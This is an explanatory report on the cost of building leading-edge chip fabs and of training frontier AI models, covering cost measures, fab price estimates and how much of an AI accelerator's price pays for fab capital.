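# What It Costs to Build a Chip Factory and to Train a Frontier AI Model

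## The two costs and how they are connected

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on two large expenses. One is building fabs, the factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon. The other is training, the long computation that turns large amounts of text, images and other data into a working AI model. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan usually pay for fabs, while AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for training. The two costs are connected because developers train the most capable models on chips that very few fabs can make, and the price of each chip includes a small share of its fab's cost.

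The public usually sees each cost as a single dollar figure. For a fab, that figure is normally the price of a factory that will make chips for years. For a model, it may be the price of the chips used in training, the part of their value used up by the training run, the cost of renting them, or the cost of the whole research project behind the model. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, the figure varies about twentyfold depending on which of these it measures.

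### From fab to model

Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Designers tailor the chip to a particular node, the industry's word for a generation of manufacturing process. Nodes have labels such as 3nm or 2nm. The "nm" stands for nanometer, a billionth of a meter, but the labels no longer match any length on the chip. The leading-edge node is the newest generation in volume use.

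Sources use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The consultancy McKinsey counts nodes of about three nanometers and below as leading edge, and calls much older ones, between 22 and 65 nanometers, "advanced". Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, uses "advanced-node" for the 3 to 5 nanometer wafers that go into AI chips. So a cost quoted for an "advanced" fab may have nothing to do with AI, and the AI chips on sale are not always made on the newest node.

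A fab makes chips on wafers, discs of very pure silicon that measure 300 millimeters across in modern plants. Making the circuits takes hundreds of steps. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned plate, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Then they add another layer and repeat the process. Manufacturers state a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. The plant in McKinsey's worked example handles 400,000 wafers a year, or about 33,000 wafer starts per month. The number of chips a fab can sell also depends on its yield, the percentage of chips without defects, so two fabs with equal wafer starts can have quite different output.

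The wafer then usually goes to a different facility, where machines cut it into small rectangles called dies. Technicians test the dies and package the good ones. For an AI chip, packaging means mounting the processor die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. The result is an accelerator, a chip built for AI computation. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples.

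Accelerators go into servers, servers go into racks, and a fast network connects the racks into a cluster inside a data center. Each of these steps adds costs beyond those of making the chips. Epoch AI's accounts of chip production include the accelerator's die, memory, packaging and board, but exclude networking, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land. A developer then runs the cluster for weeks or months to train one model. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, GPT-3 (2020) took an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips, and GPT-4 reportedly took 25,000 of a later type.

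Payment runs in the opposite direction. The AI developer, or the cloud company that rents it the cluster, pays for the accelerators. The chip designer pays the fab for wafers, and the fab's owner uses that income to recover the billions of dollars it spent on buildings and tools before the first sale. Each company along the way adds its own costs and profit. A training run uses up only part of an accelerator's value, and only part of the accelerator's price goes to the fab. An increase in the cost of a fab therefore raises the cost of training, but by a much smaller percentage.

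### Models, runs and units

Frontier AI models are foundation models, a term from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). A foundation model learns from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. GPT-3, one of the original examples, could do a passable job on many tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for.

A frontier model is a foundation model among the most advanced of its time, and there are two common ways to define which models qualify. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* includes any model that ranked in the top ten by training computation on the day of its release, so the threshold rises as models grow. Lawmakers have preferred a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting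 any later fine-tuning by the developer. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but models well behind the leaders will cross it as computation gets cheaper, so the California law requires a state department to reassess the definition every year. The moving threshold works better for studying cost trends because it follows the largest models of each year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used it to select 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023.

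Training a model consists of arithmetic on billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. Software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Most of this arithmetic has traditionally happened in pre-training, on enormous general datasets. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, often by rewarding good answers.

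Researchers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations per second. Hardware time is measured in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, so a thousand accelerators running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours. The number of chip-hours depends on more than the FLOP count, because newer chips work faster and no chip runs at full speed all the time.

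The term "final training run" matters for nearly every published figure. It means the run that produces the released model, or "the model with a name", as Denain and Wu (2026) put it in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Before that run, a company tries out ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Some of the earlier runs, which developers call derisking runs, are done only to make sure that the final run will work. Epoch AI leaves them out when it estimates the cost of a final run.

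### One job, four prices

Suppose a workshop buys a machine for $100 and does one job on it. Afterwards the machine still works, but it would now sell for $95. The cost of the job can correctly be given as $100, the money needed before it could start, or as $5, the value it used up. The other $95 of value remains for later jobs.

Accelerators behave like this machine, except that they lose value mostly because better chips come out and only slightly because they wear out. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. At that rate, a $100 machine would lose its first $5 in roughly two months, a realistic length for a training run.

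The $5, plus the electricity for the job, corresponds to a model's amortized cost, which is the share of the hardware's value that the training run used up, usually with energy added. The $100 corresponds to the acquisition cost, which is the up-front price of all the hardware in the run.

A neighbor without a machine would have to rent one. The owner might charge $10 for the same job, to cover idle days and leave a profit. The equivalent for a model is the rental cost, which is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price of renting the chips from a cloud company.

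The workshop may also have spoiled some material on practice jobs first. If those jobs used up another $7 of the machine's value, and the people who planned the work earned $8, the whole project cost $20. The equivalent for a model is its development cost, which includes experiments, failed attempts and research staff as well as the final run. R&D compute is all the computation a company uses to develop models, usually over a year. It excludes salaries and may cover many models, so it is not the development cost of any one of them.

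GPT-4's estimated costs are close to the invented numbers. Cottier and colleagues estimated its amortized cost, including energy, at $40 million and its acquisition cost at $800 million, the same ratio of one to twenty. (Both are estimates from outside the company, in 2023 dollars.) The ratio depends on how long the run lasts and how old the chips are when it starts, and across the models in the study acquisition costs were between ten and a hundred times the amortized ones. Rental estimates were about twice the amortized ones on average. The hardware value used up over the whole GPT-4 project was an estimated $90 million, excluding salaries, more than double the figure for the final run. According to the study, development costs at the frontier had already passed $100 million per model.

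Which of these measures to use depends on the question. Amortized cost is suited to judging whether a model pays for itself, since the owner will keep using the same chips afterward. Acquisition cost shows how much capital a newcomer would need and how much money is at risk if the model disappoints. Rental cost can be estimated from public prices, and it is what a developer without its own chips pays, though large customers negotiate lower private rates. It overstates the cost for companies that own their hardware. Development cost is probably closest to what most people have in mind, but it is the hardest to estimate because companies rarely disclose their experiments or pay, so both have to be guessed.

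### How published figures mix them

Headlines about the cost of training a frontier model seldom specify whether the figure covers only the final run or all of the model's development. Denain and Wu observe that people often mean only the final run, which costs much less than the full development.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that drew wide attention for its low reported training cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) gives the reported values as 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million. That is exactly $2 per GPU-hour, so the dollar amount is a rental-style figure, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by an hourly price. Press's formulas, which use the size of the model and its training data, predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, so there is no reason to think the reported number false. But *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*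 (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and that the quoted budget leaves out the computation behind the stronger model. The $5.6 million is not comparable to another company's hardware purchases or yearly research budget.

Executives' statements can be just as ambiguous. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues took this as an amortized cost, which would make the run 25 times as expensive as GPT-4's. If he meant the price of the hardware, the figure would be only a quarter more than the $800 million they estimated for GPT-4.

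Legislators also had to choose a meaning of training cost. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose computation cost more than $100 million. The bill used the rental meaning, since developers were to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. New York's RAISE Act also began with a $100 million test, but lawmakers dropped it in March 2026 and kept only the count of operations, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

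A count of operations does not depend on chip prices, but it misses some spending. For example, Casper and colleagues note that human-written training data is expensive but needs no computation, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot. A developer could stay under a limit on either money or computation by switching from one kind of data to the other, so they recommend separate thresholds for each. They also want itemized reports, so that a regulator can see what went into the total.

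### Why forecasters follow the two costs

The costs matter to forecasters first because they show who can afford to build frontier models. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only a handful of large companies and governments would be able to do so. They thought that having few developers could make it easier to coordinate on safety, but would leave the public with little oversight of a powerful technology. Acquisition cost is the better guide for anyone who wants to own the hardware. A company that rents needs less capital, provided that someone else has already bought the chips and is willing to rent them out.

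Forecasters also want to know how long the growth in computation can continue. Much of the recent progress in AI has come with larger training runs, and somebody has to pay for each increase. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* tracks both what companies spend and what they earn, because if costs keep exceeding income, growth depends on investors' willingness to cover the difference. The time it takes to build fabs can also limit growth. An Epoch AI analysis that Grunewald and Phenicie cite attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to the use of more chips, 27% to better chips and the rest to longer runs. Making more chips requires more wafers, and once existing fabs are full, producing those wafers requires new fabs. According to McKinsey, a fab usually starts initial production 12 to 16 months after construction begins in Taiwan or mainland China, and typically after more than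 24 months in Europe and the United States. Neither figure includes design and permit time.

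## What a leading-edge fab costs and why the price rises

Building and equipping a fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion for 3nm chips and about $28 billion for 2nm chips, an increase of 40%. Both figures are estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Morphy reported them in *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* before any company was producing 2nm chips in volume. The increase of up to 50% in the article's headline is IBS's forecast for the cost of the chips, not the fab.

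Another consultancy, BCG, estimated in 2023 that a fab of the 2nm generation or beyond, opening in 2026, would cost $35 billion to $43 billion. That figure covers ten years of ownership, so it also includes materials, wages, maintenance and utility bills. If BCG and IBS were describing the same plant, running it for a decade would cost only $7 billion to $15 billion, which looks too low. In McKinsey's model of an older 28nm fab, equipment and construction make up roughly half of the lifetime cost. At that ratio, a $28 billion plant would cost about another $28 billion to run, so BCG was probably assuming a smaller fab.

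### Where the money goes

Land is the first cost and usually a small one. Taiwan's government offers chipmakers relatively cheap land, water and electricity in its science parks, according to BCG. The building itself, called the shell, has to carry very heavy machines and keep them still, because a slight tremor can spoil a wafer. Some sites need extra protection against earthquakes, and the areas for the heaviest tools may need reinforced steel trusses.

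The shell contains the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Systems beneath and around the cleanroom supply power, very pure water and dozens of gases, and treat the waste. Few construction companies can build gas pipes that are clean enough. The largest cost by far is the manufacturing tools, which deposit thin films, print patterns, and etch, polish, clean and inspect the wafers.

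Chipmakers seldom publish how their spending divides between tools and construction. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts in January 2023 that the company does not give that split, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. McKinsey's figures for a 28nm fab in Taiwan allow a rough estimate. Tools account for about 35% of that fab's lifetime cost per wafer and construction for 10 to 15%. If running costs are excluded, tools make up 70 to 78% of the total and construction the rest.

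At that ratio, a $28 billion fab would contain about $21 billion of tools, leaving $7 billion for land, shell, cleanroom, power and water. Tools probably make up a larger share at the leading edge, because a 28nm fab does not need the industry's most expensive machines.

Those machines are the lithography scanners that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, and EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Older machines use much longer wavelengths, so they need several passes to print one layer of the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners. LaPedus reported in *Foundryecosystem Report* in May 2026 that they start at about $180 million each. At that price, twenty would cost $3.6 billion, about an eighth of the price of IBS's 2nm fab.

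ASML's next model, high-NA EUV, uses a different lens to print finer detail and costs about $400 million. In 2023 BCG expected fabs to need it for chips below 2nm and named it as one of the main reasons for the rising cost. TSMC has since put off buying it for production. LaPedus wrote that the company would keep using the $180 million type through its 2029 processes. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave 2030 as the starting date for high-NA, according to a Chinese-language report on the earnings call, *台积电法说会* by 张. BCG's estimate may therefore be too high for a TSMC fab that opens in 2026.

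### Price per wafer start

Fabs vary so much in size that price per unit of capacity is a better comparison than headline price. IBS's 2nm fab costs $560,000 per monthly wafer start ($28 billion divided by 50,000), compared with $400,000 for the 3nm fab.

A company that spends $560,000 can start one more wafer every month for as long as the equipment lasts, so this figure is not the cost of a single wafer. Over ten years that would be 120 wafers, each of which would also need materials, labor and power.

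The same rate gives very different totals for different fabs:

- Rapidus, a chipmaker backed by the Japanese government, plans a 2nm capacity of 25,000 wafer starts per month, according to Patel and Koch (2024) in *Clash of the Foundries*. At $560,000 each, that would cost $14 billion.
- Intel's Fab 52, which can make the company's 2nm-class chips, has a capacity of around 40,000, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. The same calculation gives about $22 billion.
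- TSMC typically builds capacity for more than 100,000 in the first few years of a new node, according to Patel and Koch. That would come to at least $56 billion, spread over several fabs.

These totals are illustrations, not the companies' actual budgets. Real costs don't rise in exact proportion to capacity, and BCG notes that fabs built next to each other can share some facilities. But the largest total is four times the smallest, even though the technology and efficiency are the same.

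### What announced projects include

It matters whether a reported cost covers one fab or a whole site, as with TSMC's planned site for 1.4nm chips in central Taiwan. Press reports put the site's cost at $48.5 billion, and the headline of TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* attaches that sum to a single fab. According to the article itself, the site, Fab 25, will house four fabs. The article also gives a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month, but it is unclear whether this means one fab or all four.

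Neither reading of the 50,000 figure gives a very plausible cost. If it covers all four fabs, the site will cost $970,000 per monthly wafer start, 73% more than IBS's estimate for a 2nm fab. If each fab can start 50,000 wafers a month, the cost drops to about $240,000, less than half of IBS's estimate.

TSMC's earlier expansions suggest something in between. The company builds its sites in phases, each roughly equivalent to a fab. Tom's Hardware cites reports that two or three phases together were starting about 60,000 3nm wafers a month by the end of 2023, or 20,000 to 30,000 each. Four phases of that size would let Fab 25 start 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, at a cost of $400,000 to $600,000 per monthly wafer start. That is close to IBS's range if the $48.5 billion pays for all four fabs and their tools.

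Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build the Terafab, a giant fab in Texas, with Intel. In a filing, SpaceX estimates the capital investment at $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion if the companies build additional ones. The $55 billion covers several phases of a large project, so it is not comparable to the popular figure of $20 billion for one leading-edge fab, which LaPedus uses it to correct. At IBS's 2nm rate, $55 billion would pay for about 98,000 wafer starts per month, almost twice the capacity of the model fab, so the filing is compatible with IBS's estimate.

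The Terafab's plans may still change. In October 2026 TSMC said it was evaluating a collaboration with the project, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei added that TSMC would have to operate any resulting fab, 张 reports.

The largest announcements cover whole campuses. TSMC's $265 billion commitment in Arizona is for 12 chip fabs and packaging plants and a research center, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). Samsung's plan for a group of plants outside Seoul, which BCG puts at $228 billion, runs for 20 years, so it averages $11.4 billion a year, less than half the price of one large 2nm fab.

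| Project | Up-front cost | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm model fab | $20 billion | One fab, 50,000 wafer starts per month | IBS estimate, from Morphy |
| 2nm model fab | $28 billion | One fab, 50,000 wafer starts per month | IBS estimate, from Morphy |
| TSMC Fab 25 | $48.5 billion | Site with four planned fabs | Press reports, from TweakTown |
| Terafab, first part | $55 billion | Initial phases | SpaceX filing (2026), from LaPedus |
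| Terafab, complete | $119 billion | All phases, if built | SpaceX filing (2026), from LaPedus |
| Samsung, near Seoul | $228 billion | Group of plants over 20 years | Company plan as of 2023, from BCG |
| TSMC Arizona | $265 billion | Campus of 12 fabs and packaging plants, plus research center | Company commitment (July 2026), from TrendForce |

### Why each node needs more tools

A fab builds up a chip layer by layer, in some 5,000 steps by Tom's Hardware's count. Moving from one major node to the next has historically added 5 to 15% more mask layers, according to BCG. (The mask is the patterned plate used in printing.)

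More layers mean more tools, even if the fab produces no more wafers. The number of machines a fab needs of a given type is the number of wafers it starts per month, multiplied by the number of passes each wafer makes through that type of machine, divided by the number of passes one machine can handle in a month. If a scanner can expose 50,000 wafers a month, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month needs one scanner for every layer it prints with that type of scanner. If the next node has three more of these layers, the fab must buy three more scanners to maintain its output. It also needs more etching and deposition tools, and a bigger cleanroom to hold them all.

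Many of the extra layers are wiring. A chip has its transistors at the bottom and a stack of metal layers above them that carry power and signals. As transistors shrink, more fit on a chip, and they need more connections. At 3nm the stack has more than 15 metal layers. Patel and Koch note that most EUV printing is for this wiring rather than the transistors.

Two recent changes in chip design add to the work of making chips. At 2nm, TSMC adopted a new transistor in which the gate, the part that switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all sides. BCG lists this among the major process changes that fabs opening around 2026 must accommodate. The second change, backside power delivery, moves the power wiring to the underside of the wafer. This leaves more room for signals and wastes less power, but the fab has to flip the wafer, bond it to a support and grind it thin before patterning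 the back. According to Patel and Koch, the total number of layers can increase by up to 20%. In a very large fab, the tools for a single layer that requires precise alignment can cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

IBS attributes the $8 billion difference between its cost estimates for 3nm and 2nm fabs to the additional EUV scanners needed to maintain the same output. Scanners alone can't explain the difference, because $8 billion would buy 44 of them at $180 million each, far more than a few extra layers require. The sum probably also includes the other tools each layer needs.

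Added layers don't fully explain the increase either. If a node adds 5 to 15% more layers and the fab's price rises by 40%, the cost per layer rises by 22 to 33%. Finer patterns need better machines at every stage, so the fab buys more tools and pays more for each one.

A chipmaker with suitable older lines can convert them to add some capacity for much less than IBS's $28 billion, which is the price of a complete new fab. It then loses the older chips those lines were making. TSMC's 3nm process reuses 85 to 90% of the tools for its 5nm process, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company has been converting some 5nm capacity to 3nm because demand is strong.

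### Does the price double every four years?

Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped finance Intel, is an old rule of thumb that the cost of a chip fab doubles about every four years. That is growth of about 19% a year, or 68% over three years.

IBS's two estimates show slower growth. TSMC ramped up 3nm production in 2023 and 2nm production in 2026, so the 40% increase took about three years. At that pace the price would double in about six years. BCG expected the ten-year cost of a fab opening in 2026 to be 33 to 66% higher than in 2023, which implies a doubling time between four years, as in Rock's law, and seven years.

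Announced prices show a similar rise. *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the stages in which TSMC's Arizona plans have grown. In May 2020 the project was to cost $12 billion. By April 2024 the company planned three fabs for more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. In July 2026 it added $100 billion for what Wei said would probably be four or more plants, so at most $25 billion each. The rise from $12 billion to as much as $25 billion again gives a doubling time of about six years. These prices are harder to compare, however, because the later plants use newer nodes and may differ in size, and some will do packaging.

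A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Intel announced Fab 32 in Arizona in 2005 at $3 billion and opened it in 2007. If costs had doubled every four years from then, as Rock's law predicts, a new fab would cost about $80 billion by 2026. IBS's estimate for a 2nm fab is $28 billion, about nine times the Intel price, so the cost doubled roughly every six years. The two fabs don't have the same capacity, but their capacities would have to differ by a factor of almost three for Rock's law to hold.

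Rock's law predicts that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, but the cost rises mainly when a new node arrives, so the doubling time depends on how far apart nodes are. Two increases of 40% nearly double the cost, which takes four years if nodes are two years apart and six if they are three years apart.

These prices are not adjusted for inflation. A fab price that doubles every six years grows by about 12% a year. BCG assumed inflation of 4% a year, so inflation could account for up to a third of that growth.

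### Building in the United States

TSMC has said that construction could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but people often apply that multiple to the whole cost of a fab. Huang gave the figure to analysts in January 2023, when he said the main reason for the cost gap was "the construction cost of building and facilities", as Xu quotes him in *how much does deglobalization cost*. When an analyst on the call applied the multiple to all capital expenditure, TSMC's head of investor relations, Jeff Su, corrected him. Huang repeated the claim about construction in July 2026, according to TrendForce.

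Tools cost about the same everywhere. A few global suppliers sell them, and McKinsey found that base prices differ little between regions. So only the construction part of the bill goes up. If construction makes up a share *c* of the cost of a fab in Taiwan, and costs *m* times as much in the US, the American fab costs 1 + *c*(*m* − 1) times as much in total. With *c* at 25% and *m* at four to five, the total is 1.75 to 2 times as much, so on TSMC's own claim an American fab costs at most about twice as much as a Taiwanese one. If construction is only 15% of a leading-edge fab's cost, the American fab costs 45 to 60% more.

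McKinsey's estimate of the construction gap is much lower. McKinsey found that building a 28nm fab, without equipment, costs at least twice as much in the US or Europe as in Taiwan. It attributes the difference to lower productivity per worker in the US and Europe, where crews work shorter hours than in Asia and stricter regulations can force companies to adopt costlier designs. If construction makes up 25% of a fab's cost, doubling it raises the total by only 25%.

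The two estimates are compatible, since four times is "at least twice." McKinsey modeled a fab for an older node, while TSMC was describing its own experience with a much more demanding one. BCG also observed that companies building their first major plant in a new region lack the experienced staff and partners that speed up construction and lower costs at home. That could explain a high multiple in 2023, but it is less convincing for 2026, when TSMC had finished two buildings in Arizona and was working on a third.

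TSMC may also have reason to emphasize high costs when it negotiates with customers and governments. Its multiple of four to five describes only its own projects, and it has not published figures that would let anyone check it. McKinsey's factor of two is a reasonable minimum.

In McKinsey's model, labor accounts for about half of the difference between what it costs to produce a wafer in the US and in Taiwan, even though it is less than 10% of costs in Taiwan. About three quarters of the labor gap comes from higher American wages, and most of the rest from higher productivity in Taiwan. Construction explains another 30 to 40% of the overall gap. Electricity is 40% cheaper in the US, which narrows the gap somewhat.

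But Huang called construction the major reason. Both could be right about their own fabs. Machines do most of the work in leading-edge fabs, and the buildings are more expensive, so capital should matter more there and wages less.

On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Huang said that the company's foreign fabs would reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026, official transcript). Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7% in the second quarter. Production therefore took up 32.3% of revenue, and three percentage points would be almost a tenth of that cost. The reduction is for the whole company, which still makes the great majority of its chips in Taiwan, so the extra cost of each foreign wafer must be considerably larger than a tenth.

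### What subsidies change

Governments pay part of the cost in most countries that want fabs. In 2023 the US offered a tax credit of up to 25% of eligible capital expenditure and grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided roughly $52 billion in total. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for plants that enter service from 2026. Taiwan's credit was 5% for equipment and 25% for research, according to BCG. South Korea offered up to 25% of the cost of facilities, and India offered up to half of a project's cost.

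Whether the American credit closes the cost gap with Taiwan depends on which construction estimate is correct. The table below sets the cost of a Taiwanese fab at 100, with 75 for tools and 25 for construction, and assumes the credit applies to the full cost of the American fab.

| US construction cost compared with Taiwan | Total before credit | After 25% credit | After 35% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
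| 2 times | 125 | 94 | 81 |
| 4 times | 175 | 131 | 114 |
| 5 times | 200 | 150 | 130 |

Taiwan's equipment credit would lower the cost of its fab from 100 to about 96. If construction costs only twice as much in the US, the 25% credit makes the American fab slightly cheaper to build. If it costs four or five times as much, the American fab remains more expensive even with the 35% credit. Grants and state tax breaks would lower the American cost further.

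Construction subsidies reduce the cost of a wafer by a smaller percentage than they reduce the cost of building the fab, because the company still has to pay for materials, labor and energy. Germany's support for a new fab in which TSMC is a partner amounts to about half of the announced investment. When McKinsey modeled a German 28nm fab with similar support, covering half of the capital and start-up costs, the cost of a wafer fell by a quarter, from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the level in Taiwan.

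### TSMC's commitments and yearly spending

On the July 2026 call, Wei added $100 billion to the $165 billion TSMC had already planned for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The added money is for "several more" fabs at 2nm and below and for advanced packaging. Asked for a schedule, he said the company had a plan but no firm dates, since the pace would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC has committed the $265 billion but has so far spent only part of it. The first Arizona fab has been producing 4nm chips since late 2024, and the second is due to begin volume production of 3nm chips in 2027.

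*Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that Wei announced an additional $100 billion at a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix on December 4, which he attended with President Donald Trump, bringing the potential total to $365 billion. Trump also used the $365 billion figure, but EconoTimes pointed out that the latest formal statements by TSMC and the US government still gave $265 billion. TSMC then confirmed the lower total, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (Focal News, 2026) and *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026). Wei may have been referring to the $100 billion from July. Until TSMC publishes a different total, $265 billion is the figure to use.

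TSMC's capital expenditure is a better guide to what the company is actually spending. In July it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The Arizona commitment equals more than four years of this worldwide budget. About 70 to 80% of the 2026 budget is for advanced manufacturing processes, about 10% for specialty chips, and 10 to 20% for packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

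The budget offers another check on IBS's estimate. The share for advanced processes is between $42 billion and $51 billion. At $560,000 per monthly wafer start, that would pay for 75,000 to 91,000 additional wafer starts per month. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC's 2nm capacity will reach about 90,000 by the end of 2026, and the company plans to expand 2nm and the closely related A16 process by 70% a year through 2028, which would add about 63,000 in 2027. The numbers are similar, even though the budget also pays for 3nm fabs and for buildings that will stand empty until their tools arrive.

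In July Huang said that TSMC's capital expenditure over the next three years would be much higher than over the past three. In October the company said it was too early to give figures beyond 2026. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected an average of $75 billion for 2027, according to 张, while Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

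## How much of an AI chip's price pays for the fab

A large AI accelerator sells for $30,000 to $40,000, and only about $500 of that pays for building the fab that made its processor. Most of the money goes to the company that designed the chip, and the largest share of the rest goes to the makers of its memory. A more expensive fab therefore raises the cost of training much less than a shortage of chips or memory can.

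### Fab capital in one accelerator

IBS's $28 billion 2nm fab processes 3 million wafers in five years if it runs at its full capacity of 50,000 a month, so recovering the fab's cost over that period requires $9,333 per wafer.

The cost of each die depends on how many usable dies a wafer yields. Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies of about 800 square millimeters each. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 65 whole dies of that size, by the usual geometric formula. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes that 40 to 70% of the B200's dies work, most likely 60%, and estimates that the wafer costs $17,000. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the two dies together cost about $900, which implies about 38 good dies per wafer.

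At 38 dies per wafer, the fab's cost comes to $246 per die and $491 per accelerator. Better yields lower both figures. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* gives 47 flawless dies per wafer for another large Nvidia processor, plus 21 with defects, some of them still usable. With 47 good dies per wafer, the fab's cost would be about $400 per accelerator.

TSMC makes the B200 on an older 4nm process, so the $491 applies to a chip of the same size made at 2nm with equally good yields. IBS's $20 billion 3nm fab works out to $6,667 per wafer and $351 per accelerator. The figure for the B200 itself is probably below $351.

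These amounts only repay the money spent on the fab, without any profit for its investors. If the investors require a 10% annual return, the 2nm fab has to recover about $12,300 per wafer, or $650 per accelerator.

### From the wafer to the finished chip

Morphy reported that IBS expected TSMC to charge $30,000 for a 2nm wafer. At that price, fab capital would be 31% of the total. The share is similar at 3nm, where the median wafer price in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is $20,000. The rest covers materials, power, wages, research and TSMC's profit.

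If running costs were about as large as capital costs, as in McKinsey's older fab, a 2nm wafer would cost about $18,700 to make. TSMC's gross margin on it would be 38%, far below the company's overall 67.7%. Part of the difference may come from older fabs, whose tools keep producing wafers after TSMC has written off their cost. The assumed five-year life may also be too short, or IBS's fab may be more expensive than TSMC's.

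The wafer is a small part of an accelerator's cost. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the B200 to break down an assumed price of $35,000, the middle of the reported range.

| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two processor dies | $900 | 2.6% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8.3% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3.1% |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 2.9% |
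| Board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 1.4% |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $28,600 | 81.7% |

Memory is the largest production cost because the B200 carries 192 gigabytes of it, at an estimated $14 to $17 per gigabyte. Packaging comes next. TSMC's CoWoS process joins the processor dies and memory stacks through very fine silicon wiring. If a finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside are lost, and they are worth several times as much as the packaging itself. Epoch AI is unsure how often this happens and estimates the loss at $420 to $1,700 per chip.

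Nvidia's gross profit has to cover its research, software and staff. IBS estimates that designing a large 2nm chip from scratch costs $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design before production). Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model, that would be about $150 each. A company that sold only 100,000 chips would have to recover $7,250 on each, so the largest designers have a considerable advantage.

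The implied margin of about 80% is for the chip alone. Nvidia earns most of its Blackwell revenue from servers and racks, whose other parts probably carry lower margins. Its overall gross margin has been about 73%. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated a margin above 85% for the older H100.

Earlier cost estimates are harder to compare because they cover different equipment. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $8,665 to manufacture, including its share of the server and networking. They used the figure to estimate the cost of Google's TPUs, which Google doesn't sell. Excluding the rest of the server, the estimate for the chip was $5,346. That seems high compared with Epoch AI's later estimate of $3,480 for the H200, even though the H200 has more memory.

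A newer breakdown covers Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives an estimated cost of $38,902 for a "Superchip", which combines two Rubin GPUs with one general-purpose processor. Memory accounts for 62% of that cost, compared with 45% for the B200. But the Superchip's total includes up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory for the general-purpose processor, so the two percentages are not fully comparable.

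### Idle fabs and longer-lasting tools

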